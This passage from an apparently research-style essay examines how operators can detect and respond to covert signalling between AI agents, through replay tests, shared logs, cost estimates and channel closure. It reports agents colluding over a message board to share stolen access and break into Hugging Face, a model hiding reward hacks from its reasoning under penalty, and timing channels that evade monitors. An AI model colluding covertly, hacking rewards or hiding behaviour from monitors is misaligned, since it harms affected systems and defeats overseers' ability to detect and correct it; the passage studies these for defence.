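The next step is to compare the flagged pair with runs of the same job, under the same load, that involved no covert signalling, including pairs of agents that had no contact. If the carrier is a file, the log may also show which agents wrote and read it. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on tracing messages from writers to readers in this way. A delay leaves no such record of its readers, because any agent sharing the machine might have noticed it.

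If the link still appears after that comparison, the operator can replay the suspected signal to the receiver in a copy of its environment. Suppose agent B changes course in 20% of replays without A's slowdown and 60% with it. With about 40 replays of each kind, the operator would detect this difference at least 90% of the time, with a 1% risk of a false positive. Testing all 109 alarms this way would take 8,720 replays and leave about eight real cases and one false one.

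This calculation assumes that B does not respond to the slowdown in any innocent pair. A cue would pass the replay test too, so the operator still has to run A with and without a receiver, or retrain both agents with a receiver that never responds.

Researchers have tried parts of this sequence on AI agents, but other parts come from different fields:

| Step | Tried on AI agents | Carried over |
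|---|---|---|
| Map shared resources | OpenAI's attacks on its own containment | Kemmerer's matrix, from computer security |
| Record timing and resource use | Approximate action times, reconstructed after the July incident | Tests of network packets and processor conflicts |
| Compare with innocent runs | Thresholds for probes; statistics on wiki edits | Pairs of people who never met, from heartbeat studies |
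| Replay the signal to the receiver | Wording, internal states and forced price cuts | Playback of animal calls, as a model for replaying delays or processor load |
| Test why the sender does it | Small networks trained with scrambled messages | Alarm calls with and without an audience |

The evidence for the replay step is strongest when the signal is carried in wording. To detect signals in timing or resource use, an operator would be relying on methods whose error rates on language-model agents are unknown.

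### When the agents have different owners

Suppose agent A belongs to a supplier and agent B to its customer. The supplier's logs record what A knew and when it slowed down, while the customer's logs record what B did next. Neither company can calculate the mutual information between the agents from its own logs alone. A replay also needs both companies, because the supplier has the recording of A and the customer has the saved copy of B. If the signalling benefits one company at the other's expense, the company that benefits has a reason not to help.

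In the July incident, the evidence took days to bring together. The agents ran at OpenAI, worked through a sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, contacted Modal, and publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents only on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems. Hugging Face had seen the attack, but the agents' messages planning it were in OpenAI's package store.

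Having each company certify its own agents would not be enough. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe security in multi-agent systems as "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. The open problems they list include attribution, or working out which agent or owner was responsible for an action.

The companies could give their records to an outside investigator, but the findings would then depend heavily on who selects the records. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample will contain too many attackers and too few agents that only read or wrote messages. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts selected by whether the agent had interacted with the board, and the investigators expanded and revised their report.

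OpenAI also allowed the investigators to publish no more than thirty raw reasoning extracts. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An agreement made before any incident could reduce these pressures by settling what each company keeps, for how long, and who chooses the sample.

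Companies might also compare records using secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic techniques that let several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their data private. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest using it for secure interaction between agents. Two companies could in principle calculate the mutual information between their agents this way, repeat the calculation for pairs of agents that never interacted, and open the underlying logs only if the real pair's result stood out. They would need synchronised clocks, and the method can't stop a company from entering false records.

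### What wider logging costs

A full log of an agent's work can contain a customer's documents, private messages and passwords. Recording only times and sizes exposes less, but McDonald and Bar Or could often recognise the subject of an encrypted conversation from the size and timing of its packets. An employee or intruder with access to an operator's timing logs might be able to do the same.

This objection is strongest for agents that work for customers. OpenAI's message boards formed during training and evaluation, where many tasks involve no customer's data. An operator could log those runs in full. For customers' agents, it could keep timing and resource records for every run but encrypt the text, open it only after an alarm, and delete it after a few weeks. Deleting earlier exchanges, however, may leave the operator unable to show what a later signal meant. In Dineen and colleagues'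 experiment, the receiver could interpret an update only because of earlier exchanges.

The log store is another resource on the operator's map. Agents that can read it or control what appears in it may be able to communicate through it.

Storing logs is cheap compared with reading them. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 in free API credits to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 per transcript. At that price, examining both agents' transcripts for each of the 109 alarms would cost about $67,000, and 100 of those alarms would be false. Ordinary runs should cost less to analyse, because many of the transcripts in the study ran to millions of tokens. But these estimates leave out the time of the investigators and of the OpenAI staff who collected data and answered questions.

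OpenAI says its response to the incident took substantial engineering work "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Logging accounts for only part of the cost and delay, because OpenAI was also rebuilding its sandboxes, restricting internet access and checking its models' behaviour. It does not give separate costs. An operator can limit the expense by collecting timing records widely and reserving close reading and replays for alarms and a small random sample of other runs. Only the random sample can reveal signalling that the detector never flags.

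### Closing a channel or watching it

An operator that finds a channel can close it, or leave it open and read what agents send. Closing it fits the "default-deny" approach that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want to adopt from computer security, in which a program can use only what its operator has expressly permitted. But some commentators on the OpenAI incident worried that closing every readable channel would encourage agents to develop ones that people can't read. They suggested that it might be safer to leave open a channel that is fairly easy to detect.

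Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, provides a way to analyse this. Baum considers an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule brings a gain $G$, the monitor catches it with probability $p$, and the penalty is $F$, the agent earns more on average by breaking the rule whenever

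$$G-pF>0.$$

Suppose a message board would raise an agent's average reward by 1 point, while a faint timing signal, which carries less information, would raise it by 0.3. The monitor detects the board 90% of the time and the timing signal 1% of the time. The operator can respond in three ways:

| Operator's policy | Message board | Timing signal |
|---|---|---|
| Watch without penalties | +1.0 | +0.3 |
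| Close the board without penalties | Unavailable | +0.3 |
| Leave the board open, with a penalty of 5 per detection | −3.5 | +0.25 |

When the operator only watches, training favours the board. Under the other two policies, the timing signal becomes the best remaining option. A better monitor would help, but Baum argues that developers would still be in a "cat-and-mouse game", because more training can also make agents better at evading it.

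The numbers don't account for how agents would come to use a timing signal. Training can reinforce only behaviour that agents try, and a signal brings no reward until a receiver understands it. An agent can read a message board as soon as it finds one, but a timing code requires two agents to adopt matching habits. Training may therefore rarely produce the signalling described in the last column, though copies of a model with shared expectations might develop it more easily.

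The rebuilt message board gives some support to the case for closing channels. The agents on it still wrote in ordinary words, so they seem to have used the easiest method still available, which was readable. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI had not penalised agents for using the earlier board. Repeated closures could eventually leave only channels that are hard to read.

Leaving a channel open also has a drawback that isn't in the table. The July board let agents share stolen access and coordinate attacks that would have been much harder for any of them alone. Watching such a channel is useful only if someone can intervene before many agents have joined. Agents may also use other channels even when one is left open, as some of the July agents did.

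An operator can also reduce what agents gain from communicating through any channel. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which would give agents stuck on such a task less reason to seek help from others. In the example above, this would lower $G$ for both the board and the timing signal, so it would not push agents from one to the other.

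### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about penalties. It describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer act on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests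 that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

If hacks increased by the same 26% as those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

The run is an imperfect analogy for covert signalling. It involved one model and no receiver, so the model only had to leave something out. Two agents that switch to a subtler signal have to keep understanding each other, which is harder. The penalty also acted directly on the model's words during training, whereas an operator who removes a shared directory changes the agents' surroundings without rewarding or punishing what they write. The run was also small and did not contribute to any production model,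 so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

The result is therefore better evidence against training agents on a detector's verdicts than against closing channels. An operator can use those verdicts to stop a run or repair a system without including them in the reward. Where agents could reach real systems, closing a known channel seems better than leaving it open, because the harm from an open channel is immediate and the shift to subtler signals is still speculative. Noise and rate limits can reduce how much information agents can send through channels the operator can't close.

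A developer could test the disagreement in an isolated environment by training three groups of agents on tasks that reward sharing information. The first group would have a watched board, the second would have its board removed, and the third would be penalized for using its board. The developer would then remove the remaining boards, give some agents random secrets, and test whether their partners could recover the secrets through timing or shared resources. If agents from the second group recovered secrets more often than those from the first, the case for leaving a readable channel open would be much stronger.
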